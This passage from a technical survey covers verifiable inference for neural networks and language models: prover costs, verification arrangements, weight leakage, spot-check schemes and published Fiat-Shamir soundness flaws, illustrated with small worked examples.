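| Prover | Workload | Commitments and openings | Other large shares |
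|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | One transformer block | 1.6–5.5% | Sumchecks, 80–85% |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, on a GPU | Commitments 18–25%, openings 5–9% | Sumchecks and lookups that the timers can't separate, 45–63% |
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | Openings 25.5% | Recomputing the network in the field, 44.0% |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | Openings 26.1% | Lookups, 27–39% |
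| ZKTorch | One feed-forward block | Commitments 56.3% | Recomputing the network in the field, 14% |

VeriDP, the sixth prover, handles small networks trained with privacy guarantees and spends almost no time on commitments.

ZKTorch, the only prover outside the sumcheck family, is also the only one that spends more than half its time on commitments. This fits Thaler's argument but is weak evidence, because ZKTorch ran on a processor with a different workload. Xia and colleagues didn't measure a Halo2 prover, but they found that most public provers able to handle large language models use sumcheck and GKR.

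At 2,048 tokens, the largest part of zkLLM's proving work was recomputing the network in the field, which isn't one of Thaler's two tasks. The prover needs every intermediate value as a field element before it can start proving, and in attention the number of these values grows with the square of the text's length. At 1,024 tokens, openings were still the largest part, at 35.9%.

These zkLLM figures may also understate the work a sound prover must do. The public code that Xia and colleagues measured did not tie the proof to the weights, and a proof with altered weights still passed.

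The time to open the weights hardly depends on the length of the text. In VeriLoRA, it was about 11.5 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Longer texts therefore spread the work of opening the weights over more tokens, but each token then needs more attention scores.

A proof can fail because it runs out of memory. Proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model didn't fit on a GPU with 40 GB of memory, but finished in 327 seconds on one with 80 GB. DeepProve used 60 GB of the host computer's memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024.

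### Sable's unit prices

Before writing Sable, Solberg built a cost model from the speed of the hardware. It has three main prices, in seconds on an H100:

- 2.3 × 10^-10 for a committed element, with the error-correcting code that Sable uses
- 1.5 × 10^-10 for a lookup
- 5.5 × 10^-11 for a term in a constraint

Committing to an element with a hash-based scheme over a small field takes only about four times as much work as handling a constraint term. With elliptic curves, committing to a full-size value takes as much work as about 200 field multiplications. Hash-based commitments over a small field have therefore removed much of the original reason to avoid committing to values, but committing to one for every multiplication in a network would still require far too many.

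For a 4,096-token proof, the model predicts about 8 × 10^10 committed elements in addition to the weights, and the proof makes 1.1 × 10^11 lookups. At these times per operation, the commitments take about 18 seconds and the lookups about 16, before the model reduces the time for early rounds, in which the numbers are still small. Lookups and commitments therefore make up most of the predicted time.

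Solberg then compared the predictions with the finished prover, which ran on an RTX PRO 6000, another Nvidia GPU:

| Proof | Predicted | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 37.7 s | 92.5 s | 2.45 |
| Four sequences of 4,096 tokens | 146.4 s | 253.1 s | 1.73 |
| One sequence of 16,384 tokens | 254.2 s | 397.5 s | 1.56 |

Solberg claimed accuracy within a factor of two, but the prediction for the smallest proof falls outside that range. The number of committed elements was within about 5% of the prediction, so the error is in the time per operation. The model leaves out time the GPU spends waiting. For the smallest proof, each layer goes through about 3,800 sumcheck rounds that are too small to keep the GPU busy, and each round takes 12 to 18 microseconds however little data it has. For the longest sequence, most of the remaining gap is in attention, where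 about half of the instructions in one large step are additions modulo p, which the model doesn't count.

### Each round waits for the last challenge

A sumcheck prover can't start a round before it knows the previous round's challenge. Most proofs in use derive the challenges from hashes, so the prover has to finish each message, hash it and fold its tables before the next round. A GPU handles the first rounds well because they contain many independent terms. The last rounds have only a few terms, and moving data between the GPU and the main processor can take longer than the arithmetic.

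*Chimera* (Farheen and Tsoutsos, 2026), a GPU program for Spartan's sumchecks, keeps the large tables on the GPU and sends only the short round messages to the CPU, which returns the next challenge. Once the tables are small enough, the CPU finishes the remaining rounds. For a problem of size 2^17, this made the sumchecks and the steps around them eight times faster, cutting their time from 673 to 84 milliseconds. For problems of size 2^24 to 2^27, the complete proof was only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. Xia and colleagues attribute the smaller speedup to the polynomial commitment, which becomes the next bottleneck. Spartan is a general-purpose SNARK built on sumcheck, and Farheen and Tsoutsos report no tests on neural networks.

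Solberg avoided data transfers between the GPU and the host computer by computing the hashes on the GPU too. Removing these transfers and other delays on the host helped more than any other optimisation. This change, together with recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it for each similar layer, reduced the time for a 4,096-token proof from 134 to 101 seconds.

Improvements to individual steps can also cancel out. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, including using Pippenger's method for the openings and keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of on disk. Proving one layer took 29.1 seconds before the changes and 29.0 seconds after. Pippenger's method made the small openings a third slower because they had too few points to make up for its fixed overhead.

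Most sumcheck provers also don't use a GPU's tensor cores, which multiply matrices of low-precision numbers and do most of the computation in neural network inference. They usually run on the ordinary integer units instead. On an A100 GPU, Xia and colleagues found that the speed of the integer units limited sumcheck more than memory speed did, while lookups spent much of their time waiting for parallel threads to synchronise. TensorZKP, a recent prover in their review, does run sumcheck on tensor cores, by rewriting it as products of low-precision matrices. Its reported speed-up over conventional GPU code is about 36 times, but the review lists no test of it on a neural network.

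### Networks with many zero weights

The prover can do less work on a matrix product if many of the weights are zero. In *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, Li, Liang and Dong present SpaGKR, a family of protocols for such networks. The version for linear layers uses the same identity as Thaler's matrix protocol, with a single sumcheck. The prover skips the zeros when it combines the rows of the weight matrix W, so its time is proportional to the number of nonzero weights.

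Li and colleagues estimate the gain by counting operations for a 512 by 1,024 matrix times a single vector. They assume that 90% of the weights are zero and count each field multiplication as ten additions. The work drops from the equivalent of 5.84 million additions to 653,000, about nine times less. In a ternary network, whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, blending takes only additions and subtractions, so the count falls to 129,000, 45 times less than the original.

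The factor of 45 combines the savings from skipping zero weights and avoiding multiplications, compared with a prover that does neither. A prover that reads every weight could also avoid the multiplications if all the weights are −1, 0 or 1. By the same formulas, it would need about 601,000 units, so skipping the zeros saves a factor of 4.7 in a ternary network. The counts leave out commitments and lookups, which take most of the time in Sable. Li and colleagues give no running times.

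Sparsity helps general-purpose provers too, because a circuit can leave out the gates for zero weights. Across four benchmarks, including a small network with many of its weights removed, Hobbit's prover was 8 to 56 times faster than earlier general-purpose SNARKs designed to use little memory. Ordinary inference on a sparse network is also faster, so the proving overhead relative to inference may not fall.

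### Proof size

General-purpose SNARKs often produce smaller proofs. ZKTorch's proof for its feed-forward block was about 15 kilobytes and took 0.07 seconds to check, although generating it took 400 seconds. DeepProve's proofs for the 270-million-parameter model were 13 to 18 megabytes and took 3 to 5 seconds to check. The workloads differ, so the proving times aren't comparable.

The sumcheck messages aren't the main reason for such large proofs. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix product adds only 36 field elements, or about a kilobyte in a 256-bit field. The choice of commitment matters more. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block in Expander with three commitment schemes:

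| Commitment | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyrax (elliptic curves) | 13.5 s | 5.8 s | 0.96 MB |
| KZG (elliptic curves) | 14.2 s | 6.1 s | 0.90 MB |
| Orion (hashes) | 9.3 s | 2.4 s | 6.56 MB |

The hash-based version also used a smaller field, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the commitment from that of the field.

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, of which 76 MiB is data the verifier needs to check the commitments at randomly chosen positions. Solberg reduced the proof from 360 MiB to this size, and the verifier's hash computations from 17.8 million to 4.2 million, partly by packing the committed values into fewer columns and sharing parts of the Merkle trees.

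A prover can shorten a proof further by proving, in a second proof, that the verifier would accept the first one. Solberg built the part of this second proof that covers the hash function and estimates that proving all 4.2 million hash computations would take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time the main proof takes. The estimate excludes the verifier's field arithmetic, for which Solberg has not yet built a circuit.

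## Who can be convinced by such a proof, and what must they trust?

A client that runs an interactive proof with a server can be confident in the answer, but it can't convince anyone else by showing them the messages, because someone who knows the challenges in advance can write messages that pass every check for a false claim. A regulator or another customer would have to take the client's word that each challenge came after the message it tests.

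### Forging a transcript

In the running example, the false claim is that WY equals the table with 51 in place of 50. Suppose a forger knows that the verifier's point will be (2, 3) and the sumcheck challenge will be 4.

1. At (2, 3), the extension of the false table is 5 modulo 101. The forger's polynomial s therefore has to satisfy s(0) + s(1) = 5.
2. At the challenge 4, the verifier will compare s(4) with W̃(2, 4) · Ỹ(4, 3) = 144, or 43 modulo 101. The forger can compute this value too.
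3. The forger looks for a polynomial that meets both conditions, and s(t) = 40 + 26t does. Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 66, which add up to 106, and its value at 4 is 144.

The forged proof passes every check. This forgery always works because a round polynomial of degree 2 has three coefficients and must meet only two conditions. In a longer sumcheck, the forger needs only one false polynomial. After that round the remaining claim is true, so all the other messages can be honest.

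A client that holds the weights can write such a transcript without the server. Even if the server signed its messages, an accepting transcript wouldn't be convincing, because the client and the server could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

By contrast, a transcript that fails a check is evidence of cheating that anyone can examine, provided the server signed each message together with everything that came before it. An honest server passes whatever the challenges are, so nobody can choose challenges that make it fail.

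### Four ways to arrange the verification

A designated-verifier proof convinces only the party whose own randomness went into it. Anyone with a publicly verifiable proof can check it at any time using it and public data.

| Arrangement | Who must be online | What must stay secret | Cryptography assumed | What a dishonest verifier could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live client with fresh challenges | Client and server, in every round | Each challenge, until the server has sent the message it tests | None if the client evaluates the weights itself, otherwise a commitment | Forge an accepting transcript, or choose challenges that expose private weights |
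| Client with a reusable secret | The server when it answers; the client can check later | The secret vector, for as long as it is in use | None | Invent wrong answers that pass, or give the vector to the server |
| Auditor or committee | The server and whoever supplies the challenges | Each challenge, or one honest member's share of it | None for one auditor; commitments for a committee | Give the server the challenges early, which in a committee takes every member |
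| Publicly verifiable proof | Only the server, while it makes the proof | Nothing, except the trapdoor of a trusted setup if there is one | A hash function and usually a polynomial commitment | Copy the proof and learn whatever it reveals |

A client with a reusable secret vector, as in Slalom, can't use its check to convince a third party. The third party would need the vector to repeat the check, and the check is useless once the vector is known. If the client instead draws new randomness for each request, as Merbaum and colleagues propose, the check still convinces only that client.

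An auditor can supply challenges on behalf of many clients, who must trust the auditor not to collude with the server. A committee spreads this trust across its members. For each round, every member commits to a random field element in advance. After the server sends its message, the members reveal their elements, and the sum becomes the challenge. The sum is uniformly random and unknown to the server beforehand as long as one member chose at random and kept its element secret. However, the last member to reveal can compute the sum first and refuse to reveal its own element. If the committee then restarts the round, a colluding server gets another attempt. With a 61-bit prime this hardly matters, because the server would need about 10^18 attempts. But the members have to respond in every round, and the proof for a network can have thousands of rounds.

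Public verification removes the waiting by deriving the challenges from hashes, but it takes the server much more work. Merbaum and colleagues compare their system with FlashProve, a zero-knowledge proof system from the AI company Anthropic. FlashProve took 58.8 seconds on an H100 GPU to prove a single next token of Llama 4 after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. Merbaum and colleagues' laptop client checked several tokens a second from the same model. But FlashProve's proofs hide the weights. Qu and colleagues designed zkGPT for providers that also want to prove their answers without revealing their models.

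Even when anyone may check a proof, doing so can be impractical for most people. Sable's proofs are 106 to 477 MiB and take 19 to 56 seconds to verify on one processor core, so Solberg describes the current version as an auditor's proof.

### Which weights does the proof refer to?

In every arrangement, the verifier needs either W itself or a commitment to it. A commitment fixes a table of numbers, but by itself it does not show that the table is the advertised model. If the server supplied the commitment, it could commit to a smaller model and still give a valid proof for every answer.

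When a model is released in Sable, a registry publishes the commitment and a digest of all other constants, such as scaling exponents and lookup tables. For an open model, anyone can recompute both from the released weights and the public conversion program. Solberg insists that the server must never supply either. A server that chose the activation table could change the function the network computes and still pass every lookup.

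The committed weights must also lie between −127 and 127, because Sable's protection against wraparound depends on this range. Anyone who recomputes the commitment to an open model checks the range in the process. For a closed model, Solberg suggests that the provider prove once per release that the weights are within the range.

Outsiders can't recompute a commitment to secret weights, but the proofs still show them that the same weights produced every answer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, mention "fairwashing", in which a provider serves a biased model to users and an unbiased one to auditors. The provider can't make this swap if the auditor and the users hold the same commitment. But outsiders must still trust someone who has seen the weights, such as the registrar in Liang and colleagues' protocol,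 to link the commitment to a model's name.

In Sable, the client must also convert the text into tokens itself and send a random number. Sable hashes this number with the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings to produce the seed.

The server can still refuse to answer. When sampling is random, it could keep refusing until the client sends a random number that produces a reply its operator wants. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals per prompt, or send the number only after the server has committed to answering. Some refusals are honest, because Sable's integer model is undefined if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. If the weights are open, the client can run the model to check whether this happened.

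### What repeated proofs reveal

A proof that isn't zero-knowledge reveals some of the numbers used in the computation. In a sumcheck with private weights, the server must tell the verifier the value of W̃ at a point the verifier chooses. In the running example, a dishonest verifier could choose the point (1, 0) and read off the weight 3. If the verifier honestly picks random points, the weights leak more slowly, since each value gives one linear equation in them. The server can prevent both leaks by hiding its messages with masking polynomials.

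A client that receives whole matrix products learns the weights much faster. In Maverick, the client knows every input y and output z = Wy, so it can solve for W after about as many tokens with linearly independent inputs as W has columns. For the largest matrices in Qwen2.5-32B, that is at most 27,648 tokens. This does no harm in Maverick, which is meant for public weights.

In Sable, the leak comes from the commitment. The prover treats a column of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and commits to the polynomial's values at twice as many points as there are weights. For two weights, 3 and 4, the polynomial is 3 + 4x, and its values at 1, 10, −1 and −10 are 7, 43, −1 and −37 modulo 101. Any two of these values determine the weights. For example, if the weights are a and b, the values at 1 and −1 give a + b = 7 and a − b = −1, so a = 3 and b = 4.

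A real column has 2^23 weights and 2^24 committed values, which the prover groups in fours. Every proof opens 153 randomly chosen groups out of 2^22. After T proofs, someone who has collected them all holds an expected fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2^22) of the groups. Half is enough to recover the column, and this happens at

T = 2^22 · ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000.

Solberg concludes that a provider using this prover for a closed model would in effect publish the model. One GPU continuously proving 4,096-token sequences, at 92.5 seconds each, would take about 20 days to produce enough proofs to reveal it. This assumes that somebody pools the proofs, which is easy if the provider publishes them.

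A hiding commitment prevents this by mixing randomness into the committed values, but this protection can be limited to a certain number of proofs. According to Solberg, FlashProve's commitment can cover at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

Sable can prove several sequences in one batch, but the verifier needs every prompt and reply in the batch. A provider that put different customers' requests into one proof would also reveal each customer's prompts and replies to the others, unless the only verifier were an auditor entitled to see them all.

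### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues check a random path through the computation instead of proving all of it. They assume the verifier's commitment to the weights is correct.

1. The server runs the model and sends the output with a hash-based commitment to all the activations (the values that the network's units compute).
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, which selects a path from one output unit back to the input, with one unit per layer.
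3. For each unit on the path, the server opens its activation, its weights and the activations that feed into it.
4. The verifier recomputes each selected unit from these values and accepts if they all match.

For Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090 GPU, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations. The proof was about 3.4 MB and took 12.44 milliseconds to verify. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove the inference and 2.36 seconds to verify it, and its proof was 183 kB.

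The guarantee, called other-model soundness, covers a server that runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's activations. It rests on two assumptions. The first, trace separation, is that if two models' outputs differ substantially, their activations do too, except with probability ε_sep. The second is that the test accepts activations that differ this much with probability at most ε_tst. A substitution that substantially changes the output then goes unnoticed with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst.

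They support both assumptions with experiments. Two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels, differed by at least 0.070 on all 176,100 paths tested. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. A copy of a model with less precise weights would presumably differ less from the original.

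These numbers also come from a different test than the verifier's. They compare the right model's activations with what its weights produce from the substitute's activations. The verifier doesn't have the right activations, so it can only check whether the committed ones are consistent with each other. If a server ran the right model on a different prompt, its activations would differ greatly from the right ones throughout the network but still pass the verifier's check in every layer after the first.

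The guarantee is much weaker against a server that can commit to any values it chooses. If the server falsifies one unit in a layer of N units, a single path catches it with probability at most 1/N. For 4,096 units, the width of Llama-2-7B, that is 0.024%, and a verifier would need about 2,800 paths for a 50% chance of catching the change. To favor a particular next token, the server could run the promised model honestly and raise only that token's final score. With Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary, a path would have a 1 in 152,064 chance of starting at the altered score.

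Anchuri and colleagues tested an attack that swaps the scores of the most and least likely tokens, and it left detectable deviations in every case. But the attacker in that test also adjusted the intermediate activations to fit the new output. An attacker who left them unchanged would create fewer errors to find. Anchuri and colleagues call full soundness for language models an open problem.

They argue that low detection rates can be enough when audits are repeated or cheating carries a penalty. With a detection rate of 1 in 4,096, the penalty must exceed 4,096 dollars to deter a server that gains one dollar from a false answer. The proofs also reveal weights. One proof contains about 786,000 activation values, and its weights take up about as much space. Roughly 9,000 proofs would therefore contain as many weights as the whole model, though with repeats.

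*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial commitments for a similar spot check. The server commits to the state after each block of the model. The verifier, which has access to the public weights, then selects some layers and recomputes a few entries in them, accepting differences within a tolerance. The scheme needs a trusted setup, and anyone who knows the setup's secret numbers could open a commitment to any value.

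The selection favours layers where a change is likely to affect the output most. A server that knew a fixed selection could cheat in the other layers, so the verifier sometimes selects at random. Suppose the verifier checks a given layer with probability p_ℓ, samples k entries there, and a fraction ρ_ℓ of the entries is wrong. It then accepts with probability at most

1 − p_ℓ · (1 − (1 − ρ_ℓ)^k),

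plus a negligible term for breaking the commitment. If the verifier picks the layer a quarter of the time and the whole layer is wrong, it catches the server in 25% of cases. If only one entry in 4,096 is wrong and the verifier samples 64, the rate falls to about 0.4%.

On LLaMA2-13B, committing and opening took the server 98.6 milliseconds after an inference of 10.2 seconds, and verification took 12 milliseconds. The scheme detected 96.02% of the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC, an earlier method that compares fingerprints of the last layer. A server that adapts to the check could evade detection more often. Baser and colleagues note that the commitment checks alone "do not establish provenance", since a server can commit consistently to a wrong computation.

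### Relying on several servers

If a client has two servers and trusts that at least one is honest, it needs no proof when they agree. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for settling disagreements. The client searches for the first step where the two computations differ, halving the range with every question, so a million steps take about 20 questions. The client then checks that step itself. The protocol requires exactly reproducible arithmetic, because otherwise two honest servers could disagree.

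Several servers can also produce one proof together without seeing the data. In *Confidential and Verifiable Machine Learning Delegations on the Cloud* (Wu, Homsi and Zhang), the client splits every weight and input into random shares that add up to it, and gives each server one share. The servers jointly run the network and then the GKR prover on these shares.

Most of the prover's work is linear in the data, so each server can do it on its own shares. To fold the pair (2, 1) with the challenge 5, the prover computes −4 · 2 + 5 · 1 = −3. Suppose one server holds the shares 60 and 30, and the other holds 43 and 72. Modulo 101, the first gets −240 + 150 = −90, or 11, and the other gets −172 + 360 = 188, or 87. These results add up to 98, which equals −3 modulo 101. The servers have to communicate only when the prover multiplies two secret values, as in the inner products used to compute each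 round's message.

Multiplying two m-by-m matrices on shares takes on the order of m³ steps per server and requires sending on the order of m² numbers. The proof adds only on the order of m² steps and m numbers, and it took 2% of the total time in the experiments. A three-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits took 2.6 seconds in total, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, took 288 seconds on three servers. Wu and colleagues report that these runs were 88 and 74.8 times faster than earlier work.

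The data stays secret as long as one server is honest, and the proof is sound even if all of them are malicious, provided the commitment's one-time setup was honest. However, Wu and colleagues' definition of soundness guarantees only that the servers know some weights and input that produce the result. Because the servers compute the commitment to the client's data, colluding servers could commit to a different model and give a valid proof of its output. A client that wants its own model used therefore has to compute the commitment itself or check it.

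## What goes wrong when the interaction is removed?

Publicly verifiable proofs rely on the Fiat-Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986 for digital signatures. The prover replaces each random challenge with a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, of everything sent so far. A hash function turns any string into a short number that looks random, so a prover that changes its message also changes the challenge. This removes thousands of round trips, but the prover now computes the challenges itself, in private and as often as it likes.

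### A sumcheck transcript, message by message

Suppose the server wants to prove Z = WY, and the verifier holds a commitment to W.

1. The server hashes the statement: the protocol's name, the matrix sizes, the commitment to W, the input Y and the claimed output Z. The result gives the random point (q, r).
2. It computes the first round polynomial of the sumcheck and hashes it together with the previous result. This gives the first challenge.
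3. It folds its tables, computes the next polynomial, hashes that with the previous result, and continues until the last round.
4. It states the values of the extensions at the final point and hashes them too, before it derives any challenge for opening the commitment.

The server then sends all its messages at once. The verifier recomputes the hashes in the same order and runs the usual checks. Each hash takes the previous hash as input, so every challenge depends on all the messages up to that point.

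Sable derives about 510,000 challenges in this way for a 4,096-token proof. Solberg starts with the weight commitment, the digest of all other constants, the sampling rules, hashes of the prompt and reply, and the client's random number. The commitments to all the intermediate values come next, and only then the challenges for the lookups. The length of each message goes into the hash before the message, because otherwise the messages 1 and 12 would give the same string as 11 and 2.

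*VRMaaS* (2026), which presents a prover for reward models (networks that score another model's answers), gives a similar list. It adds identifiers for the request, the verifier and the configuration, which tie the proof to one request.

Because every challenge depends on the whole history, the server has to wait between layers as well as between sumcheck rounds. *zkComposer* (2026) points out that the proof of one layer can't begin until the proofs of all preceding layers are complete.

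### Grinding

In an interactive proof, a cheating server gets one attempt at each round. If hashes generate the challenges instead, it can secretly discard an unfavourable challenge, change its message and hash again, which cryptographers call grinding.

In the running example, the server claims a product with 51 in place of 50, so it needs a round polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 modulo 101. There are 10,201 such polynomials of degree at most 2, and nearly half of them agree with the honest polynomial at two points. The server tries polynomials from that half until one hashes to a point where it agrees with the honest polynomial, which takes about 50 attempts on average. The remaining claim is then true, so the server can prove it honestly.

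For a degree-2 round, the expected number of attempts is about half the size of the field the challenges are drawn from. With a 31-bit prime, that is about 2^30 hashes, which take about one second at a billion hashes per second. With a 61-bit prime, it is about 2^60, which would take one machine 37 years at that rate, or a thousand machines two weeks. Sable therefore computes modulo a 31-bit prime but draws its sumcheck challenges from an extension field with about 2^124 elements, which raises the expected number of attempts to about 2^123.

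When hashes replace the verifier's random challenges, repeating a weak check no longer makes it strong. With arithmetic modulo 101, a cheating server would almost never pass 20 interactive runs of the sumcheck in a row. With hashes, it can retry each run separately until it passes, so passing all 20 takes only about 1,000 attempts.

Security therefore depends on the error of the weakest single round. In Solberg's analysis, a server that evaluates the hash function Q times succeeds with probability at most about Q · ε, where ε is the largest probability that any one challenge turns a false claim into a true one. Solberg puts ε at 2^-103.4 for Sable, so a cheating server would need about 10^31 hashes.

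In Sable's weakest round, the verifier checks the commitments at 153 random positions. On its own, this round has an error of 2^-73.4. The server has to solve a puzzle that takes about 2^30 hashes before it learns the positions. An honest server solves it once, while a cheating one has to solve it again for every attempt. A smaller puzzle of 2^11 hashes protects the lookup challenges.

The figure assumes that the hash function is perfectly random. Part of its proof also combines several known results, because Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers Sable's exact combination of commitment techniques.

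### Values left out of the hash

The bound also fails if a hash leaves out a value, because the server can then choose that value after it knows the challenge. Keuffer and colleagues' protocol has this flaw, since its first random point doesn't depend on the claimed product.

Cryptographers call the Fiat-Shamir transform weak if the hash leaves out part of the public statement. Earlier work had shown that the weak version breaks classic protocols such as Schnorr's discrete logarithm proof. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) studied the weak version in newer proof systems that were being adopted quickly, especially in cryptocurrencies.

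Suppose the hash in the running example covers W and Z but not the input Y = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The server makes an honest proof, and at the end the verifier computes Ỹ(4, 3) = 16. The extension of the table [[8,8],[7,8]] also equals 16 at that point. The same proof therefore passes for the claim that W times this table is [[19,22],[43,50]], although the true product is [[22,24],[52,56]]. A client that chose the input itself would notice the swap, but a third party with a published proof would not. If the hash left out Z instead, the server could falsify the output, which would harm the client too.

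OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this kind of flaw in six proof systems. Most of them are zkVMs, which prove that a processor ran a program correctly.

| System | Missing from the hash | Date of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed sums of its sumchecks | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's claimed lookup sum | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program's public data, including its output | 31 October 2025 |
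| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | Public input | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Starting values of its GKR proofs | 5 March 2026 |

Expander and Ceno are GKR provers, and Expander is the system whose proof of a transformer block Xia and colleagues timed.

The Jolt flaw shows how little work a forgery can take. Since the prover can leave out s(0), the verifier computes it as C − s(1) from the claimed sum C. In the running example, with the challenge 4, the last claim is then

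s(4) = 3C − 11s(1) + 6s(2)

With a challenge of 4, the honest values C = 100, s(1) = 60 and s(2) = 84 give 144. If C isn't in the hash, the server can send s(1) = s(2) = 0, derive the challenge and solve for C. If the challenge is again 4, the server needs 3C = 144, so it claims a sum of 48 and passes the check. In Jolt, several checks use the same claims, so an attacker has to solve a small system of linear equations. In Ceno, the attacker solves a quadratic equation.

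A verifier can hash the whole statement and still leave out values that it should hash later in the proof. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes such a flaw, which an audit found in September 2023 in a verifier for the blockchain Linea. The verifier had to check two opening proofs for the values of committed polynomials at two points, and it combined them with a random factor u to save work. In simplified form, it checked a + ub = 0 instead of a = 0 and b = 0. It computed u without hashing the two opening proofs, so a server could compute u first and then choose b = 1 and a = −u. The combined check then passes although both separate checks fail. In the real system, the server had to solve two linear equations for the two opening proofs, and the forgery always succeeded.

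The maintainers of gnark, the software library involved, published a security advisory in October 2023. Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that developers may take less care with such a challenge because only the verifier uses it. Neural network provers also combine many openings at the end of a proof, so their developers need to be careful here too.

OtterSec attributes the repeated mistakes partly to academic papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave the hashing to the programmer. Hashing also takes time, so programmers want to skip any value that seems safe to leave out. In a system with several modules, the author of each may assume that another module hashes a given value. Ordinary tests don't reveal the omission because they run an honest prover.

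One remedy is to hash every value automatically as the prover writes it into the proof. This still misses public inputs that reach the verifier separately, which is how the flaw got into Binius64. a16z crypto's *Testing gates* describes a test for Jolt in which the tester alters a claim so that all the algebraic checks still pass with the old challenges. The test passes only if the verifier rejects the altered claim once it derives the challenges properly. Michele Orrù's *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2026), a draft for an internet standards group, specifies a generic procedure that programmers could use instead of writing their own.

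Even with correct hashing, a server can forge a proof if the verifier skips a necessary check. zkSecurity describes a flaw in Jolt's shortened first sumcheck round, where the verifier never compared the claim for the next round with the value of the submitted polynomial at the challenge. A server could therefore join valid partial proofs of two different statements into one false proof.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

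Programmers can repair all of these flaws by adding a missing value or check. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a protocol that already hashes everything it should. In this protocol, the server uses a GKR-based argument, of the kind used in Libra and several later systems, to show that a circuit C gives the output y on some input w that only the server knows. The server commits to w, then hashes the commitment together with y and the circuit's digest (a short string that identifies C) to get the random point r at which the GKR proof starts.

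They construct a circuit C* that does the following with its input w:

1. It treats w as a circuit digest.
2. It computes the commitment to w.
3. It hashes w, the output (0, 0) and this commitment, and calls the result γ.
4. It outputs (γ, γ − 1).

The server claims that C* can output (0, 0). This is false for every w, because the two outputs always differ by 1. But the server sets w to the digest of C*. The hash in step 3 is then the same one the verifier computes, so r = γ.

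The extension of the true output is γ − t, which is zero at t = γ, and the extension of the false output (0, 0) is zero everywhere. The verifier therefore compares the two extensions at the only point where they agree. For example, if the hash is 37 modulo 101, the true output is (37, 36) and its extension is 37 − t, which is zero at the verifier's point, t = 37. The rest of the proof is an honest GKR proof of a true claim, so the verifier always accepts.

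The server has to pass the circuit's digest in as an input, because writing it into the circuit would change the circuit and therefore the digest. The circuit only needs enough layers to compute the commitment and the hash, plus a few more. The trick fails against a live verifier because the circuit cannot compute r in advance.

This attack breaks adaptive soundness, the guarantee against a server that chooses the circuit and the claim after it knows the hash function. A second version takes any circuit C and any output y* the attacker wants, and builds a new circuit that gives the same output as C on every input but lets the server prove that the output is y*.

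The new circuit computes the true output y and a number γ, and ends with the selection step

(a − b)(y − y*) + y*

with a = γ and b = γ − 1. Since a − b is always 1, the result is always y. With a = b = 0 the result would be y*, so the server gives an honest proof of the selection step for these false values. The extensions of the true and false tables of values agree wherever the first coordinate equals γ. To find γ, the circuit simulates this part of the proof, including its hashes, and reads off the first coordinate of the point where it will end. The claim that reaches the earlier layers is then true. Khovratovich and colleagues conclude that any security guarantee would have to depend on how someone wrote the circuit, because two circuits that compute the same function can differ in security.

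In the non-adaptive versions of the attack, the circuit doesn't depend on the hash function. One version uses a circuit that runs any program it is given for a fixed number of steps. The attacker gives it a program that reconstructs its own code and computes γ from it. This works for any efficiently computable hash function and commitment, but the circuit has to be extremely deep. The other version uses a shallower circuit that evaluates any smaller GKR circuit it is given, but Khovratovich and colleagues' argument for it requires commitments that can be added together, such as those based on elliptic curves. They couldn't attack hash-based commitments directly in this way, though they warn that systems that hash several separate commitments together may be exposed.

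### What the replies establish

The transform has a security proof in the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random table that everyone can query. The attack doesn't contradict this proof, because the proof assumes that the circuit has no access to the table, while a real hash function is a short program that a circuit can compute. Researchers had known since the late 1990s that this gap could make a protocol insecure, but their examples were protocols designed to fail.

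Opinions differ on how much the new case changes. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier finds the paper by Khovratovich and colleagues exciting in theory, but he expects no practical attacks and calls its setting still highly contrived. Khovratovich and colleagues point out that the protocol is standard and popular. Both are right, since the protocol is in common use but nobody would write the circuit C* except to cheat. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* leaves the transform outside its analysis and cites the attack as a reason for caution.

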